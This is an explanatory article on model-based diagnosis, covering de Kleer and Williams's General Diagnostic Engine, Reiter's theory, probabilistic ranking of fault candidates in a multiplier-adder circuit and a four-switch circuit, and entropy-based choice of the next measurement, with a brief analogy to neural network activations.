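# Ranking diagnoses by probability and choosing the next measurement, in circuits and in neural networks

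## Broken parts, conflicts and the example circuit

Model-based diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence for finding the broken parts of a device from a description of how the device should behave. A program receives the device's design, including a rule for what each part does to its inputs, and some observations of the real device. If the observations contradict the design, at least one part is broken. The program then looks for sets of parts that, if broken, would remove the contradiction.

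Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, contrasts this approach with programs that encode experts' rules of thumb, such as the medical system MYCIN. One such rule might be that a certain symptom means a certain part has failed in 90% of cases. Model-based diagnosis doesn't need rules drawn from experience, so it can be used on a device that nobody has yet seen fail, but it does need a correct model. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, point out that when observations conflict with the model, a troubleshooter assumes the model is right and the device is faulty, whereas a scientist revising a theory trusts the observations and changes the model.

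Their paper describes the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a program they tested mostly on digital circuits. They had written about the problem a year earlier, in *Reasoning About Multiple Faults* (1986). Unlike earlier programs, GDE could handle any number of simultaneous faults and had a principled way to choose measurements.

### The circuit and its two conflicts

The standard example, which Reiter credits to Randall Davis of MIT, is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Each of the five is a component, meaning a part of the device that the diagnostician assumes is working unless there is evidence to the contrary. The inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

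| Component | Rule when working | Value if everything works |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | X = 6 |
| M2 | Y = B × D | Y = 6 |
| M3 | Z = C × E | Z = 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | F = 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | G = 12 |

F and G are the outputs of the circuit. X, Y and Z are internal, and reading one of them takes a separate measurement.

Suppose F turns out to be 10. The prediction of 12 depends only on M1 making X equal to 6, M2 making Y equal to 6, and A1 adding them correctly, so at least one of A1, M1 and M2 must be broken. The set {A1, M1, M2} is called a conflict, meaning a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. Any larger set that contains a conflict is also a conflict, so GDE keeps only the minimal ones.

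Next, G is measured as 12. This is the value it was designed to have, but it still produces a second conflict. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 also works, F = 10 means that Y must be 4, whether or not M2 works. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 works too, G should be 4 + 6 = 10. Since G is 12, {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict.

That argument works backwards through the adder A1, inferring one input from the output and the other input. Signals in the physical circuit don't flow that way, but the inference uses only the equation F = X + Y, which holds as long as A1 works and can be solved for any of its three variables.

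GDE keeps track of such arguments with an assumption-based truth maintenance system, software that stores each predicted value with the smallest sets of components whose correct working implies it. After both measurements, it stores two values for Y. Y is 4 if A1 and M1 both work, and 6 if either M2 works or A2 and M3 both work. Since Y cannot be both 4 and 6, joining {A1, M1} to {M2} gives one conflict and joining it to {A2, M3} gives the other. On a harder device, the software may miss some inferences. It then finds fewer conflicts and keeps some explanations it could have discarded, but it never discards a correct one.

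### From conflicts to candidates

A candidate, or diagnosis, is a set of components that could all be broken, with every other component working, consistently with the observations. Every conflict contains at least one broken component, so a candidate must include at least one member of every conflict. A candidate is minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a candidate. De Kleer and Williams write candidates in square brackets.

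GDE builds the minimal candidates step by step. Before any observation there are no conflicts, and the only minimal candidate is the empty one, [ ], with nothing broken. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} rules that out and puts three in its place: [A1], [M1] and [M2]. Then comes {A1, A2, M1, M3}. It leaves [A1] and [M1] standing, since each belongs to it, but it eliminates [M2]. GDE tries to repair [M2] by adding one member of the new conflict at a time, which gives [A1, M2], [A2, M2], [M1, M2] and [M2, M3]. Two of these contain a smaller candidate already on the list, so they drop out. Four minimal candidates remain, each of which implies different things about the inside of the circuit:

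| Minimal candidate | X, Y, Z | What must be going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| [A1] | 6, 6, 6 | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gets 10 |
| [M1] | 4, 6, 6 | M1 multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 4 |
| [A2, M2] | 6, 4, 6 | M2 gives 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12 |
| [M2, M3] | 6, 4, 8 | M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8 |

In the two double faults, one error cancels the other at G, so the reading there can be correct even though an adder or multiplier just before it is broken.

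The same procedure works beyond arithmetic circuits. *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) applies it to the alarm system of a refrigerated medicine room. One component computes the difference between two temperature sensors and another computes their average. Two more raise alarms, one when the sensors disagree too much and one when both report a dangerous temperature. With readings of 5 and 7, the disagreement alarm fails to sound, and the temperature alarm sounds when it shouldn't. This produces two conflicts, which yield three minimal candidates: the difference calculator alone, the disagreement alarm with the averaging component, or the disagreement alarm with the temperature alarm. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) derives minimal diagnoses from conflicts in the same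 way to explain anomalies detected with a graph neural network.

### Where logic stops

The rules in the circuit's table describe how components behave when they work, but not when they are broken. This kind of description is called a weak fault model. Under a weak fault model, assuming that one more component is broken only removes a rule. Removing a rule cannot create a contradiction, so every superset of a candidate is also a candidate.

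The circuit's five components give 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of broken parts. The two conflicts exclude five of them: nothing broken, A2 alone, M2 alone, M3 alone, and A2 and M3 together. The other 27, including the set of all five components, are consistent with everything observed so far.

A strong fault model, which specifies how broken parts behave, as in *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (2014), can exclude more diagnoses than a weak one. *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1992) gives a small example. Two inverters are connected in series, and each should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The input is 0 and the final output is 1, though it should be 0. Under a weak fault model, either inverter could be broken, or both. But if inverters can fail only by sticking at 0 or by copying their input, they can't both be broken. The second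 outputs 1, so if it were broken it would have to be copying a 1 from the first. The first would then have turned a 0 into a 1, which neither kind of failure can do. Either inverter alone could still be broken. This reasoning is valid only if the model includes every way a part can fail, and for many devices nobody knows them all.

The other way to shorten the list is to prefer small candidates. Reiter built this into his definitions as a principle of parsimony, and reserved the word "diagnosis" for minimal sets. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) has a two-gate example in which blaming one gate restores consistency as well as blaming both, and prefers the single gate because it requires fewer assumptions. This preference is sensible, but it does not follow from the logic. It also does not separate [A1] from [M1], which are the same size.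 And it can mislead when some parts are much less reliable than others, because two unreliable parts may be more likely to have both failed than one reliable part.

The remaining questions are which candidate is most likely and what to measure next. Hipler and colleagues still list ranking the diagnoses and acquiring new observations among the standard responses to having too many diagnoses. GDE ranked candidates using only each component's prior failure probability, and picked the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty.

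### What GDE takes for granted

De Kleer and Williams assume that taking a measurement does not disturb the device and that a quantity, once measured, keeps its value. The second assumption excludes intermittent faults and components with memory, such as the flip-flops in most digital hardware. It may be harmless for a circuit examined over a short period, but it is false for a computer network whose routers drop out and recover. Hipler and colleagues treat such cases with "temporal diagnosis", which marks each component as normal or abnormal separately at every time of observation.

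A broken component may still give correct outputs, so correct outputs on the current inputs don't prove that it works. An inverter whose output is stuck at 1, for example, gives the correct output whenever its input is 0, and a technician who tests it only on that input will find nothing wrong. De Kleer and colleagues later noted that GDE cannot determine by logic whether a component that looks normal is broken, and relies on probabilities instead. When a component is broken, GDE treats its behavior as random and as carrying no information about the kind of fault.

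Another limit, which Reiter concedes, is that his theory needs a list, fixed in advance, of every component that might fail. An accidental bridge between two wires is not on such a list, so the theory could not represent faults of this kind, which Davis had already analyzed.

### Single faults, half-splitting and Reiter

Most earlier programs looked for one broken component that would explain every symptom. In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) surveyed these programs and found that, for simple devices without memory, they looked different but used a small core of largely equivalent techniques. If only one component is broken, it must belong to every conflict, so intersecting the conflicts is enough to find the suspects. In the example circuit, this leaves A1 and M1. Davis's program then checked each suspect by suspending its rule, keeping the rules of all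 other components, and looking for a contradiction. M2 fails this check because F = 10 requires Y to be 4, while G = 12 requires it to be 6.

The shortcut takes little computation and is often right, but it fails badly when two parts break at once. De Kleer and Williams test GDE on such a case, in which M2's output is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high. The circuit's outputs are again F = 10 and G = 12. A single-fault program would give A1 and M1 as the possible faults, although both are working.

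SOPHIE, a computer system for teaching electronics, went a step further and recommended measurements. It chose them by half-splitting, that is, by looking for a point that divides the remaining suspects into two roughly equal groups. De Kleer and Williams call the method ad hoc. It presupposed a single fault, which made both the list of suspects and the choice of a good measurement easy to compute. (De Kleer knew the system from the inside, having written the diagnostic program that SOPHIE used.)

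Reiter worked out his theory independently, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed the two papers back to back. He analyzes the same circuit and obtains the same four minimal candidates, with formal proofs where de Kleer and Williams had relied on intuition. His theory has no probabilities. De Kleer and Williams add that it has no theory of measurements, which is a little harsh, because Reiter proves several results about how a measurement changes a set of diagnoses. In one of his examples, Y is measured and found to be 5. Each of the four minimal candidates predicts either 4 or 6, so all four are wrong. Four larger ones replace them, each with three broken components, such as [M1, M2, M3]. A measurement can therefore create new minimal candidates as well as eliminate old ones. Reiter has no rule for choosing *which* measurement to make, and he acknowledges that de Kleer and Williams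 go beyond him there.

### Bayes' rule and entropy

The rule that GDE uses for belief is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E)

Here p(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, before the evidence, and p(H | E) is its posterior probability, after the evidence. p(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and p(E) is the probability of seeing it at all. Suppose a component has a 10% prior probability of being broken, and that a broken one still gives the right output half the time, while a working one always does. The probability that the component passes one test is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. If it passes, the posterior probability that it is broken is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, roughly half the prior.

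Medical researchers had applied Bayes' rule to diagnosis since the 1960s, but had difficulty with the number of conditional probabilities p(E | H) it requires. De Kleer and Williams cite a count of 2,420 for a problem with only ten hypotheses and five yes-or-no tests. Engineers have an easier task than physicians because they can calculate most of these probabilities from a model of the device.

For uncertainty, GDE uses entropy, a measure from Claude Shannon's information theory. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

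H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H now stands for entropy, not a hypothesis. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit. If one has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and if one is certain, it is zero. De Kleer and Williams explain the formula in terms of search steps. Finding a candidate of probability p is like a binary search through 1/p objects, which takes about log(1/p) steps, and entropy is the average number of steps over all the candidates. An improbable candidate takes many steps to find but is seldom the answer, so it adds little to the average. GDE uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not its ranking of measurements.

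### The same two questions for neural networks

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a neural network computes while processing an input. Activations are roughly like X, Y and Z in the circuit, since they lie between input and output and someone with access to the network can read them. As with the circuit, researchers ask whether a trained network's activations on a particular input give reason to suspect that something has gone wrong, and which of its very many internal quantities to inspect. But they have no table of rules like the circuit's, because nobody designed each activation to have a particular correct value.

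## From failure rates of parts to a ranked list of diagnoses

Twenty-seven candidates are logically consistent with the measurements F = 10 and G = 12. To rank them, GDE computes each candidate's prior probability from the components' prior failure probabilities and revises it after every measurement.

### The prior probability of a candidate

De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently of one another, so the prior probability of a candidate C is a product:

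p(C) = (product of p(c) over the components c in C) × (product of 1 − p(c) over all the other components)

Suppose each of the five components has a failure probability of 0.01. The empty candidate [ ], in which nothing is broken, then has a prior of 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. Each single fault, such as [A1], has a prior of 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096, and each double fault has a prior of about 0.000097. Each additional broken component divides the prior by 99.

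This prior gives a reason to prefer diagnoses with fewer broken components, which the logic could not do. Adding a broken component with failure probability p to a diagnosis multiplies its prior by p/(1 − p), which is less than 1 when p is below one half. If all components share such a failure rate, the most probable diagnoses are those with the fewest broken components, as *The Scheduling Job-Set Optimization Problem* (2020) notes. *Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases* accordingly treats ranking by number of broken components as a special case of ranking by probability.

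The product formula is still standard. *Do We Really Sample Right In Model-Based Diagnosis?* (2020) uses it and calls independent failure a "common assumption". The formula is popular partly because the alternative needs so much data, as de Kleer and Williams admit. For five components, the formula needs five probabilities, while a table covering every combination of failures needs 31. For twenty components, the table needs more than a million.

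But parts of a real device sometimes fail together, for example when it overheats. Suppose a shared cause breaks A2 and M2 together with probability 0.001, on top of their separate failure rates of 0.01. The probability that both are broken rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, so the product formula underestimates it by a factor of about eleven.

De Kleer and Williams say the failure rates come from the manufacturer or from observation. But Srinivas (2013), in *Modeling Failure Priors and Persistence in Model-Based Diagnosis*, which first appeared in 1995, writes that such priors are "almost never directly available". One difficulty is that a failure probability refers to a period of time, so a figure of 0.05 means little until someone specifies whether it covers a day or a week.

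Manufacturers do often publish a mean time between failures, or MTBF, and Srinivas shows how to convert it. If a working part is equally likely to fail in any hour, the probability that it has broken within t hours of last being in working order is

p = 1 − e^(−t/MTBF)

For a logic gate with an MTBF of 100 hours, this gives a failure probability of 0.095 after 10 hours and 0.593 after 90. So the same readings from the same circuit can produce a different ranking a few days later. At 0.593, adding the gate to a candidate makes the candidate more probable, so the usual preference for small candidates reverses for this gate. The formula ignores early failures and wear. Srinivas allows for them with other curves, which also require the age of the part. Where no MTBF exists, someone has to guess the rates or learn them from past cases.

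### Updating after a measurement

When a measurement of some quantity x gives the value v, GDE applies Bayes' rule to every candidate C. For this it needs p(x = v | C), called the likelihood of the reading, which it obtains from the circuit's design:

| What the candidate predicts for x | Likelihood of reading v |
|---|---|
| A value other than v | 0 |
| The value v | 1 |
| No value (the candidate is uncommitted) | 1/m, where m is the number of possible values |

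Uncommitted candidates exist because GDE has a weak fault model. If A1 is broken, the model doesn't predict F, so the 1/m rule treats every value of F as equally likely. The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(x = v), is the total probability of the candidates that predict v, plus 1/m of the total probability of the uncommitted ones. De Kleer and Williams later added known failure modes, each with its own probability, in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*.

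De Kleer and Williams call the 1/m estimate "suspect", and it complicates the computation, so in practice they replace it with 1. They argue that uncommitted candidates are mostly improbable. A minimal candidate usually determines most of the values in the device, so the uncommitted candidates tend to be those with more broken parts. They report that the change rarely affects how many measurements GDE needs.

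Strictly speaking, 1 cannot be the right probability. If a quantity has sixteen possible values, each would have probability 1 under an uncommitted candidate, even though only one can occur. In practice, the simplification amounts to crossing out every candidate that the reading contradicts and rescaling the probabilities of the others proportionally so that they sum to 1.

For the example circuit, with p = 0.01 and m = 16, the two versions give these posteriors for the leading candidates:

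| Latest reading | Leading candidates | Uncommitted likelihood 1 | Uncommitted likelihood 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [ ] | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| F = 10 | [A1], [M1], [M2] | 0.323 each | 0.323 each |
| G = 12 | [A1], [M1] | 0.478 each | 0.496 each |
| X = 6 | [A1] | 0.942 | 0.996 |

De Kleer and Williams print the figures in the third column. Those in the last column follow from applying their 1/m rule as written.

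The reading F = 10 eliminates every candidate in which A1, M1 and M2 all work. Together these candidates had a prior probability of 0.99³, or 0.9703, which leaves 0.0297 for the rest. [A1] had a prior of 0.0096, so its probability is now 0.0096/0.0297, or 0.323. None of the remaining candidates implies a value for F, so each one's probability is also divided by 16, which doesn't affect their relative probabilities.

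The two columns differ once G is measured as 12. [M2] predicts G = 10, so it is eliminated. [A1], [M1] and the double fault [A1, M1] all predict 12, because A2, M2 and M3 work in each of them. The other 24 remaining candidates predict no value for G. Giving them a likelihood of 1 leaves their weights unchanged, and [A1] gets a probability of 0.478. The 1/16 rule divides their weights by 16, which raises [A1] to 0.496. The difference is small because those 24 candidates already had little probability.

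The reading X = 6 then eliminates [M1], which requires X to be 4, and the probability of [A1] rises to 0.942. The next six candidates are double faults, each with a probability of about 0.0095.

But A1 is working. The readings come from the test case with two canceling faults, and the true diagnosis, [A2, M2], is one of the six candidates with probability 0.0095. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches some threshold, such as 0.9. A technician who stopped here would replace a working adder. In the paper, they keep measuring. The reading Y = 4 eliminates [A1] and leaves [A2, M2] and [M2, M3] at about 0.49 each, and Z = 6 then raises [A2, M2] to 0.970.

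The 1/16 rule would not have helped, because it gives [A1] 0.996 after X = 6 and [A2, M2] only about 0.0006. The arithmetic is correct. If every part really fails 1% of the time, two faults that happen to cancel are very rare, and A1 will be the broken part on most devices with these readings. With a posterior of 0.942, the diagnosis is still wrong in about one case in seventeen. De Kleer and Williams call this fault unusual, and recommend a higher threshold where a misdiagnosis would be expensive.

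### When a double fault outranks a single one

When components have different failure rates, the diagnosis with the fewest failed components may not rank first. In an extreme example from *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis* (2022), two components each fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰, and both failing is as likely as the failure of one component whose failure probability is 10⁻²⁰.

A milder version is possible in the example circuit. The figures here come from applying de Kleer and Williams's formulas to a case they do not work through. Suppose A2 and M2 each have a failure probability of 0.05, and A1, M1 and M3 each have 0.001. Relative to the fault-free circuit, the prior odds of [A2, M2] are (0.05/0.95)², or about 0.0028, and the prior odds of [A1] are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.0010. The double fault therefore starts out almost three times as probable as the single one.

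After F = 10 and G = 12, the posteriors are:

| Candidate | Uncommitted likelihood 1 | Uncommitted likelihood 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| [A2, M2] | 0.549 | 0.079 |
| [A1] | 0.198 | 0.456 |
| [M1] | 0.198 | 0.456 |

The two versions of the update rule now disagree about which diagnosis comes first. Neither [A1] nor [A2, M2] predicts a value for F, so that reading favors neither. But [A1] predicts G = 12 while [A2, M2] predicts nothing for G, so the 1/16 rule applies its factor of 1/16 only to the double fault for that reading. This turns the double fault's lead of 2.8 to 1 into a deficit of nearly 6 to 1. The double fault would keep its lead only if G had two possible values, as a single binary signal does.

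The defense of likelihood 1 fails here, because an uncommitted candidate is both minimal and probable. [A2, M2] requires A2 to produce the one wrong sum, out of all those a broken adder might produce, that exactly hides M2's error. Because that would be a coincidence, the likelihood should be well below 1, so the 1/16 rule looks better for this pair of candidates.

It is too harsh on [A1, A2], however. In that candidate, A2 is broken but adds 6 and 6 correctly, and broken parts often give correct outputs on some inputs. Using 1/16 for both cases makes a broken part as likely to produce an error of exactly the right size as to produce the correct output. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund, in *A New Bayesian Approach to Multiple Intermittent Fault Diagnosis*, use a separate parameter for the probability that a faulty component behaves correctly. They note that this probability is usually unknown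 in advance and that estimating it properly can greatly improve a diagnosis. Their program, BARINEL, estimates it while computing the posteriors.

Prior failure probabilities are the only numbers GDE's user has to supply, but the ranking also depends on an assumption about how broken parts behave. That assumption has little effect when failure rates are equal and low. When some parts are much less reliable than others, it would be sensible to also compute the ranking under an alternative assumption, and to distrust any diagnosis's lead that appears in only one of the rankings.

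### The probability that one component is broken

The probabilities so far are for candidates, which are complete accounts of what is broken and what is working. A technician with a replacement adder may instead want the probability that adder A1 is broken, regardless of which other components are broken. This is the component's posterior probability, the sum of the posteriors of all candidates in which that component is broken.

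With equal failure rates of 0.01 and likelihood 1, the component posteriors after observing F = 10 and G = 12 are 0.498 for A1 and M1, 0.020 for M2, and 0.015 for A2 and M3. The candidate [A1] has a posterior of 0.478, slightly less than the component A1, because A1 also belongs to many larger candidates. Components, unlike candidates, are not mutually exclusive, so their posteriors sum to a little more than 1.

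For this circuit, both kinds of probability point to the same suspects, but in other circuits they can disagree. Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, analyzes a chain of three AND gates with three inputs, all of which should be on. The final output is off, and a test shows that the second input is working, so the first, the third or both must have failed. Their prior failure probabilities are 0.45 and 0.4. The component posteriors are 0.672 for the first input and 0.597 for the third, so each is more likely than not to have failed. But the candidate in which both have failed has a posterior of 0.268, which makes it less likely than a failure of the first input alone (0.403) or the third alone (0.328).

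Choosing the most likely state of each part separately can thus produce the worst available diagnosis. Pearl instead focuses on finding the most probable complete explanation. His textbook section *Diagnosis of Systems with Multiple Faults* applies this idea to the same multiplier-and-adder circuit to find which set of broken components most likely caused F = 10 and G = 12.

### Three rankings of four switches

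Poole and Provan (2013), in *What is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, which first appeared in 1990, ask which of these things a diagnostician should rank. They use a circuit with four switches, a, b, c and d, that should all block current. A broken switch has shorted and lets current through. Current flows through the whole circuit if a has shorted, or if b has shorted along with at least one of c and d. The switches fail independently, with prior probabilities of 0.016 for a, 0.1 for b, 0.15 for c and 0.1 for d.

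Current is flowing. A shorted switch always conducts, so every candidate makes a definite prediction and the trouble with 1/m does not arise. Of the sixteen possible combinations of shorted and intact switches, eleven are consistent with the current. Three reasonable questions about those eleven have three different answers:

| What is ranked | Top of the ranking | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Individual components | b shorted | 0.632 |
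| Full assignments, giving the state of every switch | b and c shorted, a and d intact | 0.3395 |
| Minimal diagnoses, saying nothing about the other switches | a shorted | 0.409 |

Switch b ranks first among the components because it takes part in most of the ways current can flow. But b cannot be the only broken switch, since it needs c or d to complete a path. The minimal diagnoses are {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}, with posteriors of 0.409, 0.383 and 0.256. They overlap because {a} includes cases where other switches have shorted too. The full assignment in which only a is broken has a posterior of 0.2816, which ranks it behind the one in which only b and c are broken.

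A program that assumed a single fault would name a and nothing else, whatever the failure rates. GDE's formula multiplies in the probability that every unmentioned component works, so its candidates are full assignments, and it would put [b, c] first. (Poole and Provan list GDE among the methods that rank minimal diagnoses, which does not fit that formula.)

Small changes in the failure rates can also change the ranking. Poole and Provan point out that if c's failure probability falls from 0.15 to 0.12, the most likely full assignment becomes the one in which only a is broken, while b remains the component most likely to be broken.

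They find a problem with each ranking. A list of individual components cannot show which faults go together, and a part with a high failure rate may rank near the top even if it has little to do with the symptom. Minimal diagnoses depend on how the device's logical description is written. A full assignment must give a state for every component, even those irrelevant to the symptom, and the most probable one may still be improbable. In the four-switch circuit, the leading assignment is wrong about two times in three.

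Full assignments have another weakness, which is that dividing one outcome into more detailed cases can change which assignment is most probable. In Pearl's example, a medical test gives a patient an 80% chance of being healthy. The patient then imagines ten equally likely ways of spending a healthy future, such as different trips abroad. Each healthy scenario now has a probability of 8%, so the scenario with the disease, at 20%, becomes the most probable.

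The same can happen in a circuit. After observing F = 10 and G = 12, [A1] and [M1] are tied at 0.478. Suppose an engineer redraws M1 as two parts, each with a failure probability of 0.005, without changing the hardware. [M1] is then replaced by two candidates with probabilities of about 0.24 each, so [A1] leads each of them by two to one, even though the probability that something in the multiplier is broken barely changes. A ranking of full assignments therefore depends on how finely the model divides the device. It is fair only if the parts are roughly the units that someone would test or replace.

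### What the diagnosis is for

Poole and Provan conclude that no definition of the best diagnosis is right for every purpose. An engineer redesigning a product may want to know exactly which parts failed. A doctor needs a treatment and an explanation that the patient can understand. In a power failure, the operators may only want to restore electricity, and can look for the cause later. On this view, the goal is to maximize the expected utility of the action that follows the diagnosis.

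Poole and Provan illustrate this with invented payoffs. Suppose replacing a shorted switch gains $1, replacing an intact one loses $1, and leaving a switch alone costs nothing. Then it pays to replace only the switches that are more likely shorted than not, and b is the only one. They concede that this is a peculiar repair if the aim is to fix everything, since b cannot be the only fault. If leaving a shorted switch in place costs $10 instead, it pays to replace any switch with a posterior above 1/12, which includes all four. For these payoffs, the component posteriors are enough to choose the repair, without working out which combination of faults is most likely.

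The payoffs can also be more realistic and include the costs of repair and downtime. Srinivas considers a circuit of three logic gates after 90 hours of use, with an output that looks correct. The most probable state, with probability 0.613, is that all the gates work. The other possibility, with probability 0.387, is that an AND gate and an OR gate have both failed in a way that doesn't show on the current inputs. Replacing those two gates costs $5, while doing nothing has an expected cost of $7.75 from the downtime that broken gates would cause. The best decision is therefore to replace both gates, even though they probably work.

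Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1995) similarly write in *Decision theoretic troubleshooting* that the usual objective is to repair the device or cure the patient. They therefore look for a sequence of tests and repairs that restores a working device at the lowest expected cost.

One can test Poole and Provan's argument on their own circuit, without inventing payoffs, by fixing a goal and a number of replacements and finding the choice most likely to succeed. Poole and Provan don't do this calculation, but the probabilities below follow from their eleven assignments.

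| Goal | Replacements allowed | Best choice | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the current | One | b | 0.591 |
| Stop the current | Two | a and b | 1 |
| Leave no shorted switch in the circuit | One | a | 0.282 |
| Leave no shorted switch in the circuit | Two | b and c | 0.340 |

The argument holds up well. Each of the three winners from the earlier table is the best choice for some goal. Replacing b alone, the repair that seemed peculiar, is the single replacement most likely to stop the current, since it works whenever a is intact. Replacing a alone would work with a probability of only 0.399. But replacing b alone can't leave the circuit free of faults, because if b has shorted, at least one of a, c and d must have shorted too.

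The second row is a bigger problem for choosing a repair from a ranking of diagnoses. Replacing a and b is certain to stop the current, because every path runs through one or the other. Yet the probability that both have shorted is only 0.041, and the pair is not a minimal diagnosis. A technician who relied on the most likely full assignment and replaced b and c would stop the current with probability 0.591, the same as replacing b alone.

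The probabilities are still useful, since every entry in the table comes from the same eleven posteriors. The table does suggest keeping the whole distribution as long as possible, and choosing a single answer only when its purpose is clear. Keeping the whole distribution is easy with eleven assignments but impossible for a large device, so GDE searches for the most probable candidates and drops any whose probability is below some fraction, such as a tenth, of the highest.

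Poole and Provan acknowledge that if a diagnosis exists only relative to a goal, as they argue, there may be no neutral answer to someone who simply asks what is wrong. Pearl defends using the most probable explanation in such cases, when nobody knows the payoffs or they hardly matter. He also thinks it reasonable when someone must choose one final action and all mistakes are equally bad, or when the best explanation is much more probable than the second best. He agrees that people should stop relying on it once they have information about payoffs.

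The rankings are more likely to agree when the best candidate is far ahead of the others. If a candidate has posterior probability q, every component in it is broken with probability at least q, and every other component with probability at most 1 − q. In the four-switch circuit, the best candidate has a probability of only 0.34, which leaves plenty of room for the rankings to disagree. In the multiplier circuit after measuring X = 6, the candidate [A1] has probability 0.942, the component A1 is broken with probability 0.981, and no other component can exceed 0.058. Measurements that concentrate the probability on one candidate therefore bring the rankings together. Even then, replacing a part that probably works can be justified if the consequences of leaving it in place when it is broken would be serious enough.

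## Choosing the measurement that leaves the least expected uncertainty

Every reading takes a technician's time. De Kleer and Williams assume that all readings take equal effort, so GDE is designed to find the true candidate in as few measurements as possible. Siddiqi and Huang (2011), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction*, also judge a diagnosis by the number of measurements it takes, and they describe earlier work as reducing the entropy of the diagnoses.

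A complete plan would specify the first measurement, then a second one for each possible result of the first, and so on. The number of branches grows so fast that de Kleer and Williams judged that such a plan required too much computation. GDE uses one-step lookahead instead. For each point the technician could measure, it calculates how uncertain the diagnosis would be after each possible value, then averages the results. It recommends the point with the lowest average.

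### Why entropy counts measurements

Suppose eight candidates are equally likely and each measurement has two outcomes that split the remaining candidates in half. Three measurements will find the true one, which matches the entropy of the eight candidates, log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The two also match for some unequal probabilities. If four candidates have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a sensible technician first separates the most likely candidate from the rest, then the second most likely from the last two. This takes one measurement half the time, two a quarter of the time, and three otherwise. The average is 1.75 measurements, which again equals the entropy in bits.

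A measurement with more possible outcomes can narrow the candidates further. With four equally likely outcomes per measurement, the logarithm has base 4, and sixteen equally likely candidates need two measurements instead of the four needed with two outcomes. GDE uses natural logarithms, which correspond to measurements with e (about 2.718) equally likely outcomes, which de Kleer and Williams admit is impossible.

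Entropy only estimates how many more measurements are needed, because a real device has a fixed set of points to measure and may not have one that splits the candidates well. If each measurement has two possible outcomes, identifying a candidate with certainty takes at least as many measurements, on average, as the entropy in bits, and can take more. Sometimes several candidates predict the same value at every point, so no number of measurements can distinguish them.

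### Deriving the expected entropy

Let x be a quantity with m possible values, U the set of uncommitted candidates, and p(Sᵥ) the total probability of the candidates that predict v. Under the 1/m rule, the probability of reading v is

p(x = v) = p(Sᵥ) + p(U)/m

The expected entropy after measuring x is the average of the entropies that the possible readings would leave:

Hₑ(x) = Σ p(x = v) × H(x = v)

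Computing the expected uncertainty directly requires updating the probability of every candidate for every possible value. In the example circuit after two readings, there are 27 candidates and 16 values, so a single point requires 432 posteriors. Simplifying the formula algebraically avoids computing them.

Let q be the joint probability that a particular candidate is the true one and that the reading is v. For a candidate of probability p that predicts v, q equals p. For an uncommitted candidate, q equals p/m for each of the m values. All other pairs of candidate and value have q = 0. By Bayes' rule, the candidate's posterior after reading v is q / p(x = v), so

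Hₑ(x) = −Σ q log [q / p(x = v)] = −Σ q log q + Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v)

The sums over q cover all pairs of candidate and value. The second step holds because the q's for any one value v add up to p(x = v).

It remains to simplify −Σ q log q. A committed candidate contributes −p log p, exactly what it contributes to the current entropy H. An uncommitted candidate contributes m equal terms that add up to −p log(p/m), which is −p log p + p log m. Adding up all the candidates gives H + p(U) log m, and therefore

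Hₑ(x) = H + Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v) + p(U) log m

De Kleer and Williams give a longer derivation of the same formula in the 2006 corrected version of their paper. The formula in the 1987 original looks different but is algebraically equivalent. It sums only over the values that some candidate predicts, which is convenient when x can take many values.

If every candidate predicts a value for x, the last term is zero. The expected drop in entropy is then the entropy of the reading, so the best measurement is the one whose result is hardest to predict. The last term corrects for readings that are hard to predict only because candidates don't predict a value. If no candidate predicted a value for x, each of the m possible values would have probability 1/m and the sum would be −log m. The last term would cancel this sum, so the expected drop in entropy from measuring x would be zero.

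### Mutual information

Rearranged, the formula gives the expected reduction in entropy:

H − Hₑ(x) = [−Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v)] − p(U) log m

The bracketed expression is the current uncertainty about the reading. The term after it is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the true candidate. We could then predict x exactly under a committed candidate, but not at all under an uncommitted one. Subtracting this remaining uncertainty from the current uncertainty gives the mutual information between the reading and the candidate.

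Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the reading reduces uncertainty about the candidate by the same average amount as learning the candidate would reduce uncertainty about the reading. A device has far more candidates than any one point has possible values, so GDE calculates the reduction in uncertainty about the reading. This requires only the current probabilities of the possible readings, without any posteriors.

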